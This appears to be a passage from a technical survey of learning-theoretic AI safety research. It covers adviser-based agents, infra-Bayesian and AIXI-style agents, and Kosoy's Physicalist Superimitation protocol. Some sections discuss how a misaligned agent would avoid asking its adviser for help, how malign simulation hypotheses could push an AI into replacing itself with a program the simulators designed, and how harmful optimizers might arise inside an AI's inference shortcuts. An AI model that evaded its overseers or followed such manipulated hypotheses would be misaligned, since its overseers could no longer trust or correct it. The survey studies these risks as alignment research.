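Plaut and colleagues also assume that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. Experiments with trained networks suggest that this is hard. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Asking for help consistently improved the results, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all.

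Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a follow-up in which the adviser took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step. This works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. As Plaut notes, it also depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If the wall had been deadly, many of the requests would have come too late. Several detectors of unfamiliar situations, though more sophisticated, did no better than picking levels at random and asking at the start.

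### Expanding outward from what is known to be safe

An agent without an adviser can start from situations it knows to be safe. Liaw and Plaut, in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the agent a policy that worked well in training. In each round, the agent either uses that policy or abstains, which always earns 0. The policy can do unlimited harm in an unfamiliar situation, but its reward can't change faster than a certain rate with distance from familiar situations. If the rate is 1 and the policy earns 0.5 in a fully familiar situation, it earns at least 0.2 at a distance of 0.3, but it might lose 999.5 at a distance of 1,000.

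The agent divides the space of situations into small cells. Within a certain radius of the familiar point, it uses the policy in each cell until it has evidence that the policy does harm there. Outside the radius, it always abstains. The radius grows with the horizon, because the agent has more rounds to make up for losses from its tests. Average regret approaches zero, but only if situations arrive independently of each other and of what the agent does. A very bad action reduces reward, but the next round starts as usual, so the theorem doesn't cover traps in the strict sense.

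Matteo Turchetta and colleagues applied a similar idea to environments with states in 2016. Their agent enters a new state only if its measurements nearby imply that the state is safe and that it can get back. This deals with traps, but the agent has to know how its actions move it between states, and it can never reach a better region if the only way there is through states it can't show to be safe. The method also has no regret bound.

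### Fast agents and puzzled advisers

The theorems about advisers measure time in rounds, not seconds. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions per second and its adviser answers one question a minute. The agent would get through a billion rounds in 12 days. At the rate Plaut and colleagues prove for one dimension, it would ask about 5.6 million questions in those rounds, and the adviser would need nearly 11 years to answer them without a break. The number of delegations in Kosoy's result grows much more slowly, but her model assumes the adviser acts as promptly as the agent would. An answer that comes a minute late may be wrong because the situation has changed.

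Plaut suggests that the agent should act cautiously until help arrives, for instance by doing nothing. In one experiment he describes, researchers told language models using simulated software tools to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm. On average across 12 models, safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The researchers didn't compare this with a prompt that merely asked for care, so the option to quit may not have caused the whole gain. Quitting is fine for most office work, but a surgical robot may do serious harm by stopping halfway through an operation.

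Speed also makes rare human errors matter more. An adviser who made one decision a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly six years to make a million decisions. An agent that copied the adviser perfectly would make a million in 17 minutes. If each decision had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the agent would have only a 37% chance of surviving them all. Its regret would still be zero in Plaut and colleagues' theory, because the adviser would have done no better. They accept that the guarantee is only as good as the adviser, and suggest that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application if nobody can advise on it safely.

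Kosoy's two conditions are hard to satisfy together in situations that the adviser doesn't understand. Her agent can use an action only if the adviser might take it. Suppose the best action is to run a chemical process that no chemist understands. If the adviser never tries such processes, the agent can't learn that this one is safe, but if the adviser does try them, they will probably pick a disastrous one eventually. The conditions must also hold in every state, including states that no human has ever been in, and a capable agent may well reach some of those.

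These methods also depend on the agent asking for help. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking, and intends the approach as part of training rather than as a safeguard against agents that are already misaligned. In Kosoy's algorithm, the program itself decides when to delegate, so a learned optimizer could interfere only if engineers replaced part of the program with a trained network. They would be tempted to do so because the algorithm's explicit list of hypotheses keeps it from scaling.

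The assumptions about the adviser are reasonable for slow decisions in fields with experienced experts, such as steering a spacecraft. They are much harder to believe when people use an AI because it works faster or understands more than they do. Engineers could reduce the number of questions by having the agent ask about whole plans instead of single actions, but the consequences of a whole plan are harder for the adviser to foresee.

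## Agents that have been programmed and run

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) describes the first infra-Bayesian agent that anyone has programmed and run. The agent is built for problems where every round starts afresh and has only a few possible outcomes, such as a two-armed bandit. These problems are small enough for the program to calculate worst cases exactly. Researchers have been writing runnable approximations of another ideal agent, AIXI, for more than fifteen years, and these give some idea of what happens to an ideal agent's guarantees when it is turned into a working program.

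### Storing beliefs as corners

Aryal and colleagues store a belief as a finite list of the extreme points of a credal set, which usually has infinitely many members. The extreme points are enough because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so its lowest value over the set always occurs at one of them. For example, if an arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the program only has to store 0.3 and 0.7.

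Each extreme point consists of a probability distribution, a scale and an offset. To rate a policy at one extreme point, the program multiplies the expected reward by the scale and adds the offset. The policy's overall rating is the lowest of these values. At the start, every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

The scale and the offset are there for the update. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets a reward of 1. If not, the agent bets on red or black and gets 1 if it is right. Before the draw, a plan to bet on red has a 1/3 probability of winning in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of 2/3 whatever the proportion. So the agent plans to bet on black.

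Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it simply applied Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, black would have a probability of 0 in the worst case and red a probability of 1/3, so it would abandon its plan and bet on red. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by moving the reward from the yellow branch into the offset:

- If the 60 balls are all yellow, the scale becomes 1/3 and the offset 2/3. A bet on black is then worth 0 + 2/3, and a bet on red is worth 1/3 + 2/3 = 1.
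- If they are all black, the scale stays at 1 and the offset at 0. A bet on black is worth 2/3 and a bet on red is worth 1/3.

The worst case is still 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent keeps to its plan. In general, the program also rescales the list after an update so that a certain reward of 0 still has a value of 0 and a certain reward of 1 has a value of 1. The update is linear and creates no new corners, so the list doesn't grow as data arrive. For a bandit, the program needs only the number of pulls and the number of rewards for each arm, not the full history.

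To choose an action, the program rates each policy in a grid of candidates, some of which randomize, and draws an action from the highest-rated one. It passes both the action and the policy to the environment, so that an environment containing a predictor can respond to the policy itself.

### Four experiments

With only one extreme point, the program has only one case to consider, so it should behave like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits. They gave both agents the same hypotheses and random seeds, and the results were identical.

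The next experiment used a bandit whose odds can change every round in ways the agent can't predict. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. In the worst case, the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and the agent averages 0.3 less per round than it would with the first arm. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can average 0.5 less per round than it would with the second, if the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

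The Bayesian agents in this comparison put all their probability on one corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also pull the second arm, because that arm averages 0.6 and the first averages 0.5. The infra-Bayesian agent made the same choice without a prior. It also learned nothing, and would not switch even if the first arm gave higher rewards for a thousand rounds, since an adversary might be trying to lure it.

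The third experiment was Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box yields an average of 10α dollars and taking both yields 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The program chose optimally, taking one box above this threshold and both below it. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested how the program chooses a policy, not how it learns. The program also found the best policies in a few similar games, some of which require randomizing.

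The last experiment did involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the agent also occasionally loses 1,000 when it pulls the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent learns about the arms by Bayes' rule but plans for the worst case on whether the world is safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that acted greedily on their beliefs or used posterior sampling. The table gives regret at the end of a run. Bayesian agents with a wrong prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1% when the true probability was 99%.

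| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, wrong prior | 609.6 | 960 | 0.65 |
| 99% risky | Posterior sampling, correct prior | 28.8 | 124.8 | 0.075 |
| 99% risky | Posterior sampling, wrong prior | 595.2 | 950.4 | 0.645 |
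| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |
| 1% risky | Posterior sampling, correct prior | 1.6 | 6.8 | 0.015 |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the dangerous arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each pull loses an average of 10 to catastrophe but gains 0.4 over the other arm, for an average net loss of 9.6. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in risky worlds therefore equals the average net loss from one pull, while the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled the dangerous arm about 63 times.

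In safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6, out of a possible 40, means that it pulled that arm 99 times out of 100. It had little chance to learn that the world was safe, because it rarely pulled the better arm, the only one whose rewards could have shown this.

The infra-Bayesian agent could win only if the Bayesian agent's prior was very wrong. At a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, the better arm yields 0.7 − 10q on average, where q is the probability that the world is risky. This falls below 0.3 once q exceeds 4%, so a Bayesian who knew which arm was better and gave risky worlds a probability of 10% would have avoided that arm too. The experiment supports only the modest claim that worst-case reasoning protects an agent from a badly overconfident prior and can give up a lot of reward when the danger isn't there. Aryal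 and colleagues call the problem a "trap bandit", but it contains no traps in the sense of a permanent loss, since the next round starts as usual after a catastrophe.

### How the lists grow

The program combines beliefs in two ways. If the agent has no grounds for weighting them, the program joins their lists of extreme points, so k beliefs with m points each give at most mk points. If the agent does have weights, the program must average every combination of one extreme point from each belief, which gives up to m^k points. For 30 beliefs with two points each, the first method gives at most 60 points and the second up to about a billion.

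An agent learning which of 30 credal sets is right needs the weighted kind. Some combinations may not be corners of the new set. If all 30 beliefs concern the same two unknown quantities, at most 60 of the billion combinations are corners, and a program could discard the rest. But an environment rich enough to be interesting has many unknown quantities, so the limit of 60 would not apply.

The grid of policies grows too. With probabilities in steps of one tenth, it has 11 policies for two arms and 92,378 for ten. When actions have lasting effects, a policy must also specify an action for each possible history. An agent that looks five rounds ahead, with two actions and two possible observations per round, needs an action for each of 31 situations, so it has 2^31, or about 2 billion, policies even without randomizing.

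Aryal and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept. It handles finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and they leave continuous states, large hypothesis classes and neural networks to future work. Some work on multi-step problems is already under way. They also note that regret remains linear, so the average loss per round doesn't shrink. Kosoy's IUCB and the other bandit algorithms with better regret bounds explore optimistically or by calculated randomization, and this program does neither.

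### AIXI with context trees

The most obvious way to make AIXI computable is to run every program up to a certain length for a limited time in each round. Hutter designed such an agent, AIXItl. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that computing power would have to grow very rapidly for brute-force versions of AIXI to make linear gains in intelligence.

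*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced both AIXI's prior and its planner with versions that need much less computation. The resulting agent, usually known as MC-AIXI-CTW, uses context trees as its hypotheses instead of programs. A context tree predicts the next bit of an observation from the most recent bits of the agent's history, and it can use a longer stretch of history in some situations than in others. For each context, it counts how often a 0 and a 1 came next. The prior gives more weight to smaller trees, which preserves AIXI's bias toward simple hypotheses.

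There are 26 context trees that use at most the last three bits, 458,330 that use at most the last five, and 210 billion that use at most the last six. In the experiments, the limit was between 32 and 96 bits. The program calculates the exact Bayesian average over all the trees without going through them one by one, because the trees share branches. Each node stores one number, which averages with equal weight over two possibilities, that the tree stops there or that it also uses the next earlier bit. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, which has seven nodes when the limit is six bits.

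A frugal prior would need this sort of shortcut, and Aryal and colleagues' program has nothing like it. The drawback is that a context tree is a very simple model. It cannot represent an object that has been out of sight for longer than the stretch of history the tree covers.

Planning exactly would mean considering every possible sequence of actions and observations. Veness and colleagues tested their agent on a version of Pacman with four actions and 65,536 possible observations, which gives about 5 × 10^21 sequences when looking four moves ahead. The agent instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures and gives more simulations to actions that have gone well so far. In Pacman it ran 500 simulations per move.

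The agent came close to optimal play on eight small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a poker game with three cards. It needed from 2,500 rounds of experience in one of the mazes to 5 million in poker, and the search took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds per move on a workstation of the time. The agent did at least as well as two rival learning algorithms on all eight. In Pacman, which has about 10^60 underlying states, it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors.

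The agent retains part of AIXI's guarantee. Veness and colleagues prove that if the next observation depends only on a limited number of recent steps, in a way that never changes, the agent's estimate of how much reward any fixed policy will earn converges to the true value. The average squared error falls roughly as (log b)/b after b rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million cuts the bound on this error by a factor of about 500. If there are also no traps, they argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible.

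This second result requires the agent to plan for the whole of its remaining life, with enough simulations to cover every possibility, but in the experiments it looked only 2 to 12 moves ahead. A full Bayesian planner would work out for itself when to try something new in order to learn. That took too much computation, so Veness and colleagues made the agent take random actions during training. They concede that their argument "isn't completely rigorous", because it covers countable classes of models and theirs is uncountable. So the proof concerns an agent somewhat better than the one they ran, in environments much simpler than the real world. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

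Restricting the hypotheses this much had one safety advantage, because a table of how often each bit followed the previous few dozen bits has almost no room for a malign hypothesis containing an intelligent agent. A richer class of hypotheses would be more useful but might include such malign hypotheses again.

### Later approximations of AIXI

Most of the research that followed tried to enlarge the class of hypotheses. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) bases the agent's predictions on features written in formal logic instead of on the last few bits, so they can depend on events from long ago. An algorithm first selects the useful features, and the context-tree method and Monte Carlo search then work as before. Twenty years after Hutter introduced AIXI, Yang-Zhao and colleagues still described a good practical approximation of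 it as an open problem. Their agent can't change its features after the initial selection. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) addresses this by allowing new knowledge to be added while the agent runs.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that uses neither a model of the environment nor a planner. For each action, AIQI predicts the total future reward it would receive if it took that action and then carried on as usual, with later rewards counting for less. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. As its predictions improve, so does its behaviour. Kim and Lee prove that in the long run the agent stays within any chosen distance ε of the best achievable value in every environment of its class.

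The proof requires the agent's class of predictors to include the correct one. The correct predictor depends on how the agent behaves, which depends on its predictors. One way to satisfy this condition is to use a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. No ordinary computer can implement one in general.

The constants in the theorem are also large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent must add up its rewards over 917 steps before it knows whether a prediction was right. It needs about 1,300 separate predictors that take turns, so each gets a new data point only about once every 1,300 steps.

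This guarantee does not protect against traps, because it uses the lenient standard that Plaut and colleagues criticized, under which an agent in Hell counts as successful. AIQI also never stops taking random actions, so it will eventually enter any trap that stays within reach.

Kim and Lee also ran experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI, but the theorem covers such a program only if its class of predictors includes the correct one.

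### Networks trained on random programs

Another line of research approximates only the part of AIXI that predicts, Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to approximate it. They generated random programs in a language that has only seven instructions but can express any computation. They ran each program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained the networks to predict up to 256 symbols of its output, one at a time.

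Training a network on the outputs of randomly generated programs should teach it the Solomonoff prior without anyone writing the prior down. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, as the prior requires. Suppose 80% of the generated outputs that begin with a certain string continue with a 1. The network minimizes its average loss by predicting 1 with a probability of 0.8, which is what a Bayesian with this prior would predict. The network therefore replaces a calculation over all programs with a single pass through its layers. The networks only predict, so there is no planner to replace.

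Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences from random context trees, for which the context-tree method gives the best possible predictions. Larger networks did better throughout, and large transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step) matched the context-tree method. Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for the outputs of random programs, but all the networks did better on them than a loose benchmark calculated from the programs' lengths. Transformers trained on these outputs also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs held up better.

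Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that their training data lead to Solomonoff induction in the limit. Reaching that limit requires ever longer programs and running times, unlimited data, a network large enough to represent the answer, and a training method that finds it. They say they can't guarantee universality for the networks they trained.

Most programs drawn uniformly at random do nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues raised the share of interesting ones by a factor of 137 by favouring certain programs, and proved that this preserves universality as long as every program keeps some chance of appearing. More recent work uses the idea to train general-purpose models. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) repeatedly passes random data through random computations, and proves that the result approaches a universal distribution. In *Self-Play Pretraining with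 Zero Data* (2026), a generator searches for programs in a similar minimal language, and a second model learns from their output. Both methods are meant more to produce useful training data than to reproduce Solomonoff's prior faithfully.

It is hard to tell from a network's results how closely it imitates Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good prediction doesn't show that a network weights hypotheses by the length of their programs, because it may only have picked up statistical regularities. For example, a short program can print the digits of pi, but they look random to any method that only counts which digits tend to follow which.

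Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated the errors that an imperfect copy of the ideal predictor can make. If a network's total expected loss, averaged over all environments according to the prior, is only 0.01 bits above the ideal predictor's, its average squared error is also close to the ideal, but it can still do badly in a single environment. Suppose the network guesses at random for the 10,000 symbols after an opening string that has a probability of one in a million. This adds at most 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 bits to its average loss. In an environment that always starts with this string and is otherwise fully predictable, each guess adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 5,000. If a 20-bit program describes that environment, the ideal predictor's total squared error there would be at most about 14.

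In general, the extra error in a single environment can grow in proportion to η · 2^K, where η is the excess in average loss and K is the length of the shortest program for the environment. So a network can score almost perfectly on average and still fail completely in a rare situation. Li and Teng propose giving important but rare environments a larger share of the training data, which requires engineers to know in advance which environments those are. If a family of such environments gets 1% of the data, the bound on its average extra error falls to the order of 10.

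## Physicalist Superimitation as a specification without an algorithm

All the agents described so far maximize a reward they are given. Under Physicalist Superimitation, the agenda's proposed alignment protocol, the AI would instead work out what its user values. Those values may concern things that neither the user nor the AI ever observes, so the AI needs hypotheses about the whole world, not just its own observations. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy and Appel's theory of such hypotheses.

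### Which programs the universe runs

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computations. The physical part describes the world in the hypothesis's own terms, such as particles or tennis balls. The computational part is a table of every program's output, and the agent doesn't know most of these outputs. As elsewhere in infra-Bayesianism, the belief is a set of probability distributions. It links the two parts. For example, the number on a calculator's screen depends on the table's entry for that calculation.

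The bridge transform uses these links to calculate which programs the universe runs. Kosoy explained the idea in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the hypothesis makes a prediction about the physical world for each output. If the two predictions are identical, nothing in the world depends on the program, so there is no reason to think it is running. If they have no outcome in common, the program is certainly running. If they partly overlap, a smaller overlap gives a higher minimum probability that the program is running. For example, if a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.4 when it is 0, the predictions overlap by 0.4 for "lit" and 0.1 for "unlit", or 0.5 in total. The program therefore runs with a probability of at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

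This works only if the agent's belief leaves the output undetermined. If the belief is a single probability distribution, as in ordinary Bayesianism, almost every program counts as running under the transform.

An agent that knows its own source code can find itself in the universe in the same way. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent first supposes that its program would respond to a red room by raising its left hand, and then supposes that the program would raise its right hand instead. If the physical world differs between the two cases under that hypothesis, then the hypothesis implies that the universe is running the agent's program with a red room as input.

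The agent's preferences are also about which programs run and what they output. On this view, a person in pain is a computation, and the agent can care whether the universe runs it without ever observing the person. The theory treats a perfect simulation of a person as that person, and it doesn't count identical copies separately. Many people would object to this, but defining preferences over programs means that a user with eyes and hands can have the same values as an AI with a camera and a terminal.

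The bridge transform is computable in simple finite cases, but the calculation grows extremely fast. Ten programs with yes-or-no outputs have 1,024 possible tables, and the transform works with sets of tables, of which there are about 10^308. Nobody has worked out how far shortcuts could reduce this. In finite cases, a small error in a hypothesis makes only a small difference to the result, but it can make a large one if there are infinitely many physical states. For example, suppose a lamp has a brightness of exactly 0.5 if a program outputs 0 and slightly more if it outputs 1. The program is certainly running however small the difference is, but if the difference is zero, there is no reason to think so.

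### The steps of the protocol

In its simplest form, the protocol goes through every hypothesis in the AI's prior and does the following:

1. It finds all the agents in the universe that the hypothesis describes.
2. It picks out the user from among them.
3. It discards the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
4. It infers the user's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the user values it.

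The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, evaluating outcomes under each hypothesis by the utility of the user in that hypothesis.

#### Finding the agents

The bridge transform gives the programs that are running, and an agency measure decides which of them are agents. For every possible goal and prior, the measure takes the length in bits of the shortest program that would achieve the goal at least as well as the policy being scored, and subtracts the bits needed to describe the goal and the prior. The policy's score is the highest result. Suppose no program shorter than 10,000 bits plays chess as well as a machine does, and the rules of chess and a suitable prior take 1,000 bits to describe. The machine then scores at least 9,000. A rock achieves the goal of staying where it is, but a program of a few bits would do so equally well,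 so the rock scores about zero.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't reveal what an agent wants, because any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Kosoy's answer is that describing such a goal takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour itself, so the goal adds almost nothing to the score.

The measure is uncomputable because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a task. A computer can keep searching for shorter programs, but it can't in general verify that it has found the shortest, because some of the remaining candidates may never halt. Both terms of the score have this problem, so an estimate of their difference can be too high or too low. Kosoy plans to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure based on the frugal prior, which is still missing.

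A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kosoy's *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (2023) raised another difficulty, which is that some very capable agents might get low scores. A program can't score much more than its own length, and programs that explicitly search for the best plan can be very short. A measure that limited computing time might avoid this problem, because a short program that tried every plan would be too slow to do well.

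#### Picking out the user

Kosoy imagines that the AI starts up in a room with its user. The user can read everything on the AI's terminal, and the AI watches the user through a camera. The two quickly affect each other, and no other agent has such a link with the AI at that stage. To detect these links, the protocol can treat one agent's action at a given moment as random and calculate how much another agent's observations would reveal about it. This is computable in finite cases once the agents are known, but the AI would have to repeat the calculation for many pairs of agents and many moments, in every hypothesis.

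The method depends on where the protocol sets the threshold for agency. If the threshold is too low, a fly in the room might count as the user, or as a second user, in which case the AI would discard the true hypothesis. If it is too high, the AI might not recognize the user as an agent.

The AI considers the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by making the user easier to satisfy.

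#### Inferring what the user wants

The natural candidates for the user's utility function are the goals that give the highest or nearly the highest agency score, and there may be several. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent is optimal for two different utility functions, the two must agree about rewards in the long run. The conjecture is false as stated, though a modified version might be true.

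Inferring the user's values is also in tension with improving on the user's behaviour. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the inference can presumably be exact only for a perfect agent, whose behaviour nobody could improve on. For an imperfect agent, errors in the inferred values might cancel out what the AI gains by planning better. Kosoy therefore wants to give the AI a separate advantage, such as a faster computer. Like a metacognitive agent, the AI could then run programs that the user has no time for. Nobody has proved that this advantage would outweigh the errors.

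Many people object that humans don't have utility functions. Kosoy replies that asking whether an AI is aligned already assumes that people have fairly definite values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though it is not perfectly well defined, since it is unclear exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a good reason to start with a simple model of human values, but it doesn't show that the agency measure would find the right values in someone whose choices are inconsistent.

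#### Choosing a policy

The last step is ordinary planning under uncertainty, which is uncomputable with the Solomonoff prior. If there are traps, it is NP-hard even when the possible environments are a list of small MDPs.

Kosoy doubts that averaging over hypotheses is the best way to combine the possible users' preferences, because it misses opportunities for them to trade. In the example she gave Filan, one user likes apples but lives in a universe better for growing bananas, and another likes bananas but lives in a universe better for growing apples. Suppose each universe can produce 10 of the fruit that grows well there or 2 of the other, and the AI will be able to tell which universe it is in. The simplest version of the protocol grows 2 apples in the first universe and 2 bananas in the second. If both users care about fruit in either universe and give each universe a probability of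 one half, each expects 1 piece of the fruit they like. If the AI instead grows the fruit that grows best in each universe, each user expects 5.

In the bargaining variant, the AI takes the policy from the simplest version as a starting point and looks for the policy that maximizes the product of the possible users' expected gains over that starting point. In the example, each user gains 4, so the product is 16. The calculation now involves a bargainer for every hypothesis that contains a user, and the AI has to infer a prior as well as a utility function for each.

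### Why simulators should have less power over the AI

Because an agent like AIXI describes the world through its own observations, its hypotheses need bridge rules, which specify where its camera is and how particles and fields translate into pixels. These rules can be very long, which gives malign simulation hypotheses an advantage. The simulators in Christiano's example could live in a simpler universe and record the AI's observations in something easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy supposes that this makes the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one. The AI would then consider it 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely.

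The simulators could then make their hypothesis predict that something terrible will happen unless the AI replaces itself with a program they designed. The AI would replace itself before it could discover that the prediction was false.

A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rules, because the agent finds its place in the universe by looking for its own program. The true hypothesis therefore no longer needs the extra bits to describe those rules. Kosoy and Appel think simulators could still attack such an agent, but would not have an overwhelming advantage.

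The first version of the protocol, PreDCA, added a filter that discarded any hypothesis in which an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing seemed malign. Kosoy had no concrete plan for a classifier that could recognize malign agents. The current version relies instead on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which states that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. If this is true, the AI will believe it is in a simulation only if its user would also have good reason to believe it, and the user would then want the AI to act on that belief.

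The argument for the conjecture involves two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe each other closely. Alice is much more powerful, so simulators have more reason to simulate what she sees. If both are ordinary agents like AIXI, Alice will give simulation hypotheses more weight than Bob does. But anyone who simulates Alice's experience in detail must also simulate Bob, because she is watching him. If Bob is a physicalist, he knows that his program runs in that simulation too, so he should give simulation hypotheses as much weight as Alice does.

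Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it may not apply to real users. The simulators might fool the AI with a crude copy of the user that the user wouldn't identify with. Kosoy suggests the protocol could accept crude copies as users, but it would then need a way to decide how crude a copy could be. The AI and the user must also start with similar priors. If all mistakes are reversible, both will learn the truth anyway, but different priors could matter in a world with traps. When Kosoy first proposed the idea, she also thought the two agents might need similar utility functions. That could make the argument circular, since the AI is supposed to get its utility function from the user.

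Finally, the user has to be a physicalist agent, and it is unclear whether humans are. Kosoy has sketched an alternative in which the AI privileges the user's point of view, rather than its own, in its hypotheses. A simulation hypothesis with simple bridge rules could mislead such an AI, but it could also mislead the user.

### Programs that the user doesn't want to run

In the original theory, the bridge transform could show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because any description of the world might be a coarse version of a finer one in which more programs run. Even a complete description in terms of quantum fields might leave out something smaller. The agent plans for the worst case, so if it wanted a program not to run, it would have to assume that the program was running no matter what action it took.

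The theory therefore allowed only preferences under which running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel called this the monotonicity principle. Suppose an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It can prefer red to green, but it can't dislike green. It must rank seeing neither as the worst outcome and seeing both as the best. The principle also implies that the destruction of everything would be the worst possible outcome, and that creating a separate world full of misery could never be bad.

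Most people would disagree, so an AI with such preferences couldn't fully share its user's values. Kosoy and Appel thought this might do little harm in practice, because an AI would seldom have a reason to run programs that its user hated. But they noted that an AI with several users might create a separate world for each of them. One user's world might contain things that another considers atrocities, and the AI would ignore the second user's objection.

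Kosoy had called monotonicity by far the biggest problem with the framework, and a revision published in 2025 removes it. Kosoy devised a more conservative bridge transform, which assumes that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must be. This allows the agent to prefer that a program not run.

A drawback of the revised transform is that a more precise hypothesis can introduce possibilities that a vaguer one excluded, which couldn't happen with the original. For example, if a hypothesis contains no information about a program or its relation to the physical world, the revised transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent then adopts a more precise hypothesis that specifies the program's output, the transform implies that the program is running. Kosoy also thinks that even under the revised theory, an agent can learn that a program is running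 but can't become confident that one isn't. This limits what anyone could prove about an AI whose user wants to prevent certain computations.

### What is still missing

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes that the protocol specifies the function to optimize and is "not the algorithm used for optimization". She hopes a fast algorithm can approximate it, and points out that for small MDPs an algorithm can approach the performance of an ideal Bayesian without calculating the exact Bayesian update. When Filan asked how hard it would be to compute a physicalist agent's decisions, she said it depended on the prior and that the general question was "very much open".

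The comparison with small MDPs is imperfect because the learner in those problems sees its reward and can tell when it has done badly, whereas Physicalist Superimitation's AI would never observe the user's utility directly. Kosoy notes that when rewards are hidden, assuming there are no traps is no longer enough to make learning possible.

The defence against malign hypotheses also depends on the missing algorithm. A commenter on PreDCA suggested that a harmful optimizer might arise in the shortcuts an AI uses to update its hypotheses, even if none of the hypotheses were malign. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm proven, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct hypothesis. Such an algorithm would answer the objection, but nobody has one for physicalist hypotheses.

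Kosoy has sketched what learning would mean for a physicalist agent. She divides the agent into three parts: a simulator that runs any program it receives, a learner that decides which programs to run and studies the results, and a controller that acts in the world. During training, the learner uses only the simulator and receives no observations from outside. It then writes a program for the controller, which follows that program from then on.

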